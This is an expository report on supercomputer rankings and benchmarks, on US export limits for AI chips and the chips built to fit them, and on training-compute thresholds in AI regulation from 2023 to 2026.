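3. It calculates the shortfall b - Ax in 64-bit arithmetic, using the original matrix.
4. It uses the rough factors again to turn the shortfall into a correction, adds this to x, and returns to step 3 until the answer is accurate enough.

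A round of correction takes about 4N^2 operations, and the factorisation takes about N/6 times as many. With 10 million equations, that ratio is 1.7 million, so even fifty rounds add almost nothing to the arithmetic. The program's score uses practically the same operation formula as HPL's. The test is easier in one respect, because its matrix has large diagonal entries, which let the program skip the row swaps that HPL requires.

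HPL-MxP's rules did not specify how many bits the low-precision numbers should have. Lockwood reports that AIST, a Japanese national research institute, ran the test on its ABCI 3.0 computer once with 16-bit and once with 8-bit numbers, and that the machine appeared in both sixth and tenth place on the same ranking. By June 2026 TOP500 had merged the two results into one entry in eighth place, with speeds of 2.368 and 1.216 exaFLOP/s, so the choice of precision nearly doubled the machine's score.

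The main ranking, the Top500, does not accept HPL results that use the Ozaki scheme. The scheme splits each 64-bit number into several short ones, multiplies the pieces on a chip's fast low-precision units and adds up the results. It can match the accuracy of 64-bit hardware and finish much sooner. Lockwood objects in *HPC In An AI World* that the ranking has come to measure the speed of 64-bit circuits when it should measure how fast a machine solves the equations.

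Each position is reasonable. If the editors admitted the Ozaki scheme, some old machines could rise on the list through new software alone, and comparisons with earlier years would be harder. By excluding it, they rate AI chips well below what the chips can do on the same problem. Anyone writing a rule that counts FLOP, including an AI law, has to decide how to treat low-precision numbers.

### How precision reverses the order

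LineShine leads El Capitan by 21.5% on HPL in the June 2026 list, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast on HPL-MxP. The table gives both results for six machines and the time each machine would need, at each speed, to perform 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

| Machine | HPL (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | Gain | Days for 10^25 FLOP at HPL speed | Days at HPL-MxP speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
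| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 53 | 15 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 64 | 7 |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 86 | 10 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 114 | 10 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 | 116 | 15 |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 | 855 | 35 |

(TOP500's own table gives El Capitan a gain of 9.6, because it divides by an earlier HPL result of 1.742 exaFLOP/s.)

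LineShine would finish 11 days before El Capitan at HPL speeds, but about a week after it at HPL-MxP speeds. JUPITER Booster has less than half of LineShine's HPL speed but nearly the same HPL-MxP speed. SoftBank's CHIE-4 gains the most, ranking 21st on the Top500 and seventh on HPL-MxP, ahead of Fugaku, which is more than three times as fast on HPL.

The right-hand column is the better guide to training, although real runs also lose time to communication and failures. El Capitan's 2.1-fold lead on HPL-MxP is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

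### LineShine's design

LineShine's LX2 processors are general-purpose central processing units (CPUs). The other four machines above one exaFLOP/s get most of their speed from accelerators, while LineShine has its matrix units inside the CPU. According to *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, LineShine's designers wanted to avoid the overhead of moving data between a CPU and a separate graphics processor.

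Each of the 304 cores in an LX2 has a unit that multiplies each number in a column of eight 64-bit numbers by each number in a row of eight, and adds each product to a running total. These 64 multiplications and 64 additions make 128 FLOP per clock tick, the figure implied by LineShine's listed peak speed. LineShine is "CPU-only" in the sense that it has no separate accelerators, but ServeTheHome points out that it still relies heavily on accelerator circuits.

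The design also explains the small gain on HPL-MxP. According to Lockwood's notes, the chip runs at 60.3 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and about 240 in 16-bit, a ratio of 4. Nvidia's P100 had the same ratio in 2016, and LineShine's measured gain of 3.6 is close to that. The chip is much faster on 8-bit whole numbers, at 960 trillion operations a second, but HPL-MxP results so far do not show whether LineShine can use this speed for training.

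Memory is the design's weak point. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, which can deliver 4 terabytes a second, and 256 gigabytes of slower memory. In the whole machine the fast memory adds up to about 1.5 petabytes, while the matrix in LineShine's HPL run filled 11.3. HPL can tolerate this, but HPCG needs at least 6 bytes from memory for every operation. A rough upper limit for LineShine's HPCG speed is therefore

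4 x 10^12 bytes per second ÷ 6 bytes per FLOP x 45,360 processors ≈ 30 petaFLOP/s.

The machine reached 22.0, which was still enough for first place on that test.

Even the size of LineShine is uncertain. The list's core count implies 45,360 processors, or 22,680 nodes with two processors each. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which describes using the machine to train AI models of the forces between atoms, lists 20,480 nodes for the full machine. Lockwood lists 23,552. Someone estimating the machine's capacity from its hardware could be off by up to 15%, depending on which figure they used.

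### How people received it

Many reports treated LineShine as evidence of whether American export controls work, because it reached first place without American chips. Dongarra said in *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings* (Xin, 2026) that China could develop technology as good as existing technology, or maybe better, despite the controls. He also called LineShine the first computer with only CPUs to reach exascale. That is true among listed machines, but OceanLight, one of the two unlisted Chinese machines, also had only CPUs and had supposedly reached 1.05 exaFLOP/s by 2021.

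Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, offers a less flattering explanation of the design. He thinks a country with enough money and electricity can build a simple machine and make it very large, while others have to pack more speed into less space. The power figures partly support him, since LineShine draws 42% more power than El Capitan for 21.5% more speed on HPL.

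LineShine is good evidence that the controls did not prevent China from building a leading scientific computer. It is much weaker evidence about AI, the main target of the American limits on chip exports since 2022, because the machine falls behind at low precision.

Its builders did want to overtake El Capitan, as Xin (2026) reported in *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine* seven weeks before the June list came out. But scientists also use the machine. 翁 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that 22 programs have run at the scale of the whole machine, and that one of them was a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize.

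The entry fits the idea that Chinese laboratories had withheld machines to protect their suppliers, because the Shenzhen centre had been on the American Entity List since 2021. Dongarra notes that the public information about LineShine leaves out who manufactured the processor and by what process. Morgan reports that the centre designed the processor with Huawei.

China has not resumed submitting all its systems. *Breaking the Training Barrier* used a second exascale machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 45,056 in all. Writing about the November 2026 list, the organisers said nobody had reported another big Chinese system (TOP500).

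### The November 2026 list

The ten fastest machines were the same in November 2026 as in June. LineShine stayed first, but China had only 18 systems on the list, down from 202 nine years earlier. That put China seventh among countries, while the United States led with 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

The list added 27 new systems, the fewest ever, down from 45 in November 2025. The fastest, a South Korean machine with Nvidia chips, entered in 12th place at 343 petaFLOP/s. The total speed of all 500 systems rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s. It had risen by 25% in the previous six months, but LineShine alone accounted for more than half of that increase.

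Strohmaier said in November 2025 that nobody had proof of what caused the slowdown. 翁 reports that the organisers think growth has moved to "AI factories", large clusters for training and running AI models. Morgan blames budgets for scientific computing more than technology. Lockwood adds that scientific centres have to wait for new chips until AI companies' orders are filled. In November 2025 the only B200 systems he could find on the list had eight chips to a server, while AI companies were already filling data centres with racks of 72 linked chips.

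These explanations are compatible, and the shift to AI is probably the underlying cause of most of them. China stopped submitting most of its new systems years earlier, so withheld Chinese machines cannot explain a sudden drop between 2025 and 2026.

The list's editors are also handing control to the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, which will run the Top500 through its special interest group on high-performance computing. Dongarra, Strohmaier and Horst Simon will stay on the steering committee. Lockwood hopes this will lead to new rules. He thinks the three men did not have time to resolve questions like the one ABCI 3.0 raised.

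### How much AI capacity the list omits

Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the June 2026 list, is one of the few large company-owned AI machines with an entry. It has 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips and reached 561 petaFLOP/s on HPL, so it is useful for comparison.

According to 翁, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI chips have the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, or about 1,040 Eagles. The combined HPL speed of the whole Top500 equals that of about 35 Eagles. By this rough measure, the world's AI chips have some 30 times the capacity of the list.

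The world's AI chips would not reach 30 times the list's total if they all ran HPL, because Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by their speed on low-precision arithmetic, and many newer AI chips are relatively slow on 64-bit arithmetic. Some AI chips are in Top500 machines and are counted in both totals. The 15 million also includes chips spread over many sites, often used to answer users' questions, which nobody could combine into a single machine. But even if the true ratio were a third as large, the list would still leave out most of the world's fast computing.

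The gap is also widening quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At the end of 2025, five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the total.

Estimates of individual machines are less complete. In 2025 Epoch AI published a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, assembled from company announcements, news reports and other public records. Its researchers estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. It could not include machines that nobody had written about, and the researchers often had to infer a machine's speed from a reported number of chips. The largest machine they knew of in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had about 200,000 chips, nearly 14 times as many as Eagle, and was not on the Top500.

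The Top500 has good measurements of a shrinking share of the world's large computers, while Epoch AI has rough estimates of a larger share. A regulator who wants to know which companies could train a model above a compute threshold would learn more from Epoch AI's estimates.

### Why the owners do not submit

Lockwood writes that the AI and cloud companies never really started submitting results. The HPL run itself is short, at two hours and seven minutes for JUPITER Booster. But engineers have to tune the program and keep every part of the machine working at once, and Lockwood notes that JUPITER's run used all 5,884 of its nodes, which is rare in normal use. The run produced 1.00018 exaFLOP/s, just enough to make JUPITER Europe's first listed exascale machine. A public laboratory may find that milestone worth the effort. For the owner of a private AI cluster, running HPL "becomes a distraction",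 according to the headline of *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The score would also understate what the machine can do, because HPL doesn't use an AI chip's low-precision units. SoftBank submitted CHIE-4 anyway, and it ranked 21st, although it ranks seventh on HPL-MxP.

A third reason is that the companies no longer need the ranking to impress anyone. Lockwood argues that HPL scores used to help convince politicians that a computing centre was doing good work, but that politicians now understand "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" or "gigawatts" without a benchmark. Secrecy is probably less important than it seems, because companies often advertise their GPU counts and power capacity themselves. Cloud companies that rent computers to scientists have more reason to submit, which may explain why Microsoft entered Eagle.

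Chip counts and gigawatts are cruder proxies than the LINPACK score. A hundred thousand chips can be several times as fast as the same number from an earlier generation, and a data centre's power figure may include cooling or planned capacity. Owners can also announce either number without completing a test run.

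## Export limits on AI chips and the chips designed to fit them, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department again began to limit exports of computing hardware using numerical performance thresholds. The new limits, aimed mainly at China, applied to individual chips instead of whole computers, since companies build AI machines by linking thousands of identical accelerators.

The old export limit on computers, 70 weighted teraFLOPS by 2023, was still in force, but it counts only 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip at the time, runs at 9.7 teraFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, which gives it a score of at most 9 weighted teraFLOPS. The score does not include the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers, 312 teraFLOP/s, which is the speed that matters for training.

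### The two conditions of October 2022

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its connections to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in total, counting both directions but leaving out the connections to memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to at least 4,800.

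Exporters took both figures from the maker's manual or brochure, so nobody had to run a test. The bureau would normally refuse the licence.

The condition on links between chips reflects how companies train large models. They spread the work over thousands of chips that have to exchange results at every step, so slow links leave the chips waiting. Similarly, the 2006 formula for computers added processors together only if special hardware connected them.

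The bureau later named the product of speed and bit length total processing performance, or TPP. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Many AI chips can use the same circuits for one 16-bit operation or two 8-bit ones, so halving the bit length doubles their speed and leaves the TPP unchanged.

MTOPS, the unit of the 1990s, handled this badly, because it weighted a 16-bit operation at 1/2 and an 8-bit one at 5/12. The same chip would have rated, in trillions of operations a second,

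16-bit numbers: 300 x 1/2 = 150

8-bit numbers: 600 x 5/12 = 250

so the rating depended heavily on which numbers the exporter chose.

TPP is not neutral either, because the exporter has to use whichever bit length gives the highest score. Going by the speeds in Lockwood's notes, LineShine's LX2 processor would score about 3,900 on 64-bit numbers and 3,800 on 16-bit ones, but 7,680 on 8-bit whole numbers. An American chip with these speeds would be well over 4,800 only because of its 8-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running finished models than for training them.

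### The A800 and the H800

By early November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800 chip. It had the same processing speed as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In March 2023 Nvidia added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that Nvidia designed its chips for China around the limit on link speed.

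The limits had closely matched the A100's specifications. Its score of 312 x 16 = 4,992 was 4% over the processing limit, and its links ran at exactly the 600 GB/s limit, so Nvidia had to change only one specification to get below them. A larger flaw was that a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so one with slow enough links could have any processing speed. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing limit, and needed no licence.

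Slower links were a handicap, but engineers could reduce it by rearranging the work so that chips exchanged less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The bureau had already written in October 2023 that chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### A new measure in October 2023

Nvidia designed chips to fit the link-speed limit within weeks, and the bureau responded by replacing link speed with a different second measure instead of lowering the limit. The Commerce Department had kept MTOPS for 15 years while repeatedly raising the limit, but it replaced the 2022 test after one year.

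Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the two quantities are

TPP = 2 x MacTOPS x bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres.

MacTOPS measures trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The area includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

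The bureau spelled out the formula because companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate the 2022 score. The 2022 rule took the bit length from the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, so an exporter could have argued for either 8 or 32, a fourfold difference. The 2023 rule uses the bit length of the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies.

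Nvidia's published specifications for the A800 are enough to work out its status. The chip performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 16-bit numbers and has an area of 826 square millimetres, so

TPP = 2 x 156 x 16 = 4,992

performance density = 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04.

In 2022 the A800 needed no export licence because its chip-to-chip links ran at 400 GB/s, below the limit of 600 GB/s. From November 2023 it exceeded two limits, as the lines below for data-centre chips show.

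| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau |

After a notice, the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a licence.

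The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut an A100 into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664 and the same density of 6.04, still over the limits. Cutting it into four would have put each chip under the limits, with a TPP of 1,248, but buyers would have had to link many more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press statement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, that it had designed the density limit to "preempt future workarounds".

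The bureau exempted chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP was below 4,800. It wanted to spare consumer products such as gaming cards, but the exemption made a chip's legal status depend partly on how the maker advertised it. Exporters in the 1990s faced a similar problem when they had to judge whether a Chinese customer was civilian or military.

### Chips for the revised rule

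Nvidia designed the H20 to fit these new limits. Its published 16-bit speed of 148 teraFLOP/s gives a TPP of 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. A chip with a TPP near 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres of silicon to stay under the density limit, and that is close to the largest single chip that factories can print. The density rule therefore worked as intended in one respect, since Nvidia had to use a very large piece of silicon for a fairly slow chip.

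| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 has faster links than the H800 because the export rules no longer limited link speed. It has only about 15% of the H100's processing speed, but it reads memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. Fast memory matters most when a trained model is answering questions, because the chip then spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. The TPP formula leaves out memory speed, which LINPACK also hardly tests.

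Nvidia also redesigned a gaming card to fit the export limits. The RTX 4090 had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285, over the limit for consumer chips. The RTX 4090 D, which Nvidia made for China, has 11% fewer active processing cores and a TPP of about 4,707.

In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to stay within a particular limit and the chip still let China do AI, she would restrict it the next day. The government did not tell Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence until April 2025, under the next administration. The order also covered other chips with the H20's memory speed or link speed, neither of which was part of the 2023 measure. A few months later, the government agreed to let sales resume.

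### The industry's case

When Nvidia announced the A800, it said, correctly, that the chip met the government's clear test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The 2022 text covered chips that "are programmable to have" the faster links, so Nvidia had built the restriction into the chip. A legal limit also defines what makers may sell, and the bureau had said that it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade. The A800 was a worse chip than the A100, which seemed to be the rule's purpose.

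A member of Congress passed on another objection, from a constituent, that foreign and Chinese products would replace American ones if those disappeared. The bureau answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls. In August, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese chips already dominated their home market. This supports the objection only in part, because Beijing was also restricting imports of Nvidia's chips.

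The industry has a strong legal case. Officials chose the limits, and a company that designs a product just below a limit is not evading it. If the product defeats the limit's purpose, officials limited the wrong thing. The industry's case is weaker on the rule's aim, more so for the H800 than for the H20. The bureau wanted to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI for military use, and the H800 kept all of the H100's processing speed, while the H20 gave up most of it.

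### Quotas for whole countries

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence for the most advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. Hogan Lovells (2025), a law firm, notes that most of the rule was to apply from 15 May. Like the tiers of 1996, it treated countries differently according to their relations with the United States. It also used TPP in a new way, to set a quota for most countries of 790 million TPP up to 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip. TPP is easy to add up, but the total doesn't show whether the chips are in one data centre or many.

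The quotas never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement, but none had appeared by June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, explains that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

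### The H200 and the limit of January 2026

The 2026 limits fitted chips that were already on sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed applications for China to be considered one by one, instead of normally being refused, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By their makers' specifications, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, within 1% of the limit, and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

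The figure of 21,000 is more than four times the 4,800 at which a licence had become necessary in 2022. Memory speed, which the H20 had shown to be missing, was now part of the test. The bureau also attached conditions that had nothing to do with speed:

- Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American orders.
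- Chinese customers had to screen their own remote users.
- An independent American laboratory had to check a sample of each shipment against the specifications in the application.

The laboratory check was a departure from MTOPS and the 2022 test, which both relied on the maker's figures.

Licences did not quickly lead to sales. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian report of a Bloomberg story, says that US authorities had allowed Nvidia and AMD to supply several hundred thousand AI chips to Chinese customers, including some on a Pentagon list of companies that help the Chinese military. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China issued import licences case by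 case. James reports that the US allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

The approvals depended on officials as well as the numerical limits. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

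### Supercomputers and rented chips

The 2022 rule also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers, whichever chips they used. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical speed of at least 100 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (KPMG, 2022). A hall of 20 by 15 metres with a 4-metre ceiling has roughly that volume.

AI data centres soon reached the rule's threshold of 100 petaFLOP/s. Judging by the LINPACK result of Microsoft's Eagle, fewer than 2,600 H100s are enough. A year after the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether its definition of a supercomputer would increasingly cover ordinary commercial data centres. The Top500's founders had avoided this problem by defining a supercomputer relative to other machines.

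A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. The bureau noted in 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and asked cloud providers for ideas. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule that CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes as an attempt to stop customers from getting round the existing limits through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

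The US Commerce Department extended licence requirements to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, the countries named in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Chinese customers used chips in those countries over the internet. The chips were legal to ship there, so a lower limit on total processing performance (TPP) would not have closed this gap.

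## Training-compute thresholds enter AI law, 2023 to 2026

Export rules limit the speed of the chips a company can buy. In October 2023 the US government began to regulate what companies did with their chips, based on the number of operations used to train a single AI model. A company whose model exceeded a threshold could still train and release it, but had to report to the government. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

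### The executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Companies developing such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the models' weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

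The order told the Commerce Secretary to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, three interim conditions applied:

- Developers had to report a model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- The figure was 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins.
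- Owners had to report the location and total power of a computing cluster if its machines stood in one data centre, had network links of more than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, probably because these models are much smaller and officials feared people would use them to design pathogens. Epoch AI estimated that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had already passed it, with about 6 x 10^23 operations.

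The cluster condition was based on computing speed, like the export rules, and applied whether or not the owner trained a large model. Its requirement for fast links in one building also resembles the 2006 export formula. But the order did not specify the numerical precision at which to measure speed. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold was either 101,000 or 51,000 H100s, depending on which precision the owner used.

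The cluster figure and the model figure fit together fairly well. Training runs typically use less than half of a cluster's theoretical speed. At 40%, a cluster that only just met the condition would need

10^26 ÷ (0.4 x 10^20 per second) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days,

to reach the reporting figure for models. The government would have known about the machines that could train such a model within a month.

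In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It kept the 10^26 threshold for models and raised the network-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second. The department never finalized the rule, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers must document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

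According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. Biden's order also counted integer operations, but this matters little while companies train mostly with floating-point numbers.

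The total includes pre-training (the main run on a large body of text), fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The Commission has issued guidelines on how to count it. They also treat a lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition is relative, like the Top500's definition of a supercomputer, so the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model. Because the 10^25 figure is fixed, the law will presume that more and more models are among the most advanced when they are not.

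The legislators expected this and called 10^25 an initial threshold. The Commission must amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. It does so through a delegated act, which it adopts alone and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months. American export officials, by contrast, believed that they could not replace MTOPS without Congress.

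### How a provider can contest it

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Companies plan training runs in advance, so the two weeks usually start before a model passes the threshold. This early start may be necessary, because a cluster with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would pass 10^25 operations in three days.

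The provider may send arguments with the notification to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to prove this about its own model, so a general complaint that training compute is a poor measure of danger would not be enough. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

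The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex to the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024), lists the criteria. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, and the training compute, which officials may also infer from the cost, time or energy of the training. The Commission must also consider the model's autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

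A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

The threshold is therefore a default that officials can override for a single model, whether its training compute is above or below the figure. The American chip rule of 2022 did not let officials make such an exception for the H800, so they had to write a new rule to restrict it.

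### Why 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 x 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The European threshold of 10^25 is half that amount, and the American threshold of 10^26 is about five times GPT-4's total. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission explained that 10^25 would capture the most advanced models of the time, which it listed as GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Biden's order does not include a reason for 10^26. That threshold excluded existing models and covered the next generation, which suited a duty to report on training runs that companies were planning or had under way.

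Both governments took the largest models of 2023 as a reference point and chose a nearby power of ten, rather than deriving the figure from evidence that models become dangerous at a particular amount of compute. Export officials had set the MTOPS limits in much the same way, based on the computers they expected on the market.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out in March 2024 what the two figures meant in money. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a company rented H100 chips at $2 an hour and trained with 8-bit numbers at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed:

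2 x 10^15 operations per second x 0.4 x 3,600 seconds ≈ 2.9 x 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ 2.9 x 10^18 ≈ 35 million chip-hours, or about $69 million.

He added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the cost to about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25. On the older A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point units, 10^26 operations cost $119 million before adding that 50%.

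Clark concluded that probably very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral had spent more than $10 million on its Mistral Large model. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law.

Clark's own company was sure to be among those affected, but his calculation can be checked. Most developers were still training with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast as 8-bit numbers, so 10^25 operations would have cost them about $21 million. That was still cheap for a well-funded company, so his conclusion holds.

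### Cost and revenue tests in American law

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. The first version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have kept the law current as algorithms improved, but it would have required developers to predict a model's performance before training it.

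Legislators removed that clause and added a cost test to reassure smaller companies. The final bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model came under the bill if it used at least 3 x 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have changed only with inflation.

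At Clark's prices, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so in 2024 the two parts of the test nearly coincided, but they would soon have diverged. If the price of an operation halved, 10^26 operations would cost about $52 million, and a model would need some 1.9 x 10^26 to be covered by the bill. A cost test thus raises the compute threshold automatically as hardware gets cheaper. However, it doesn't measure what a model can do, and companies have some freedom in how they calculate costs.

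The bill would have imposed stricter duties than any law described here. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. An expert group he convened afterwards advised against relying on training compute alone.

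Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and other major changes, and replaces the cost test with a revenue test. Every company that has trained a model above the threshold, or has begun to, must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

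The revenue test applies to the company instead of the model, and some scholars would go further and regulate developers as a whole. The test spares universities and small firms, but it would also leave a start-up that has raised billions and not yet sold anything with only the lighter duties, whatever it trained. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions.

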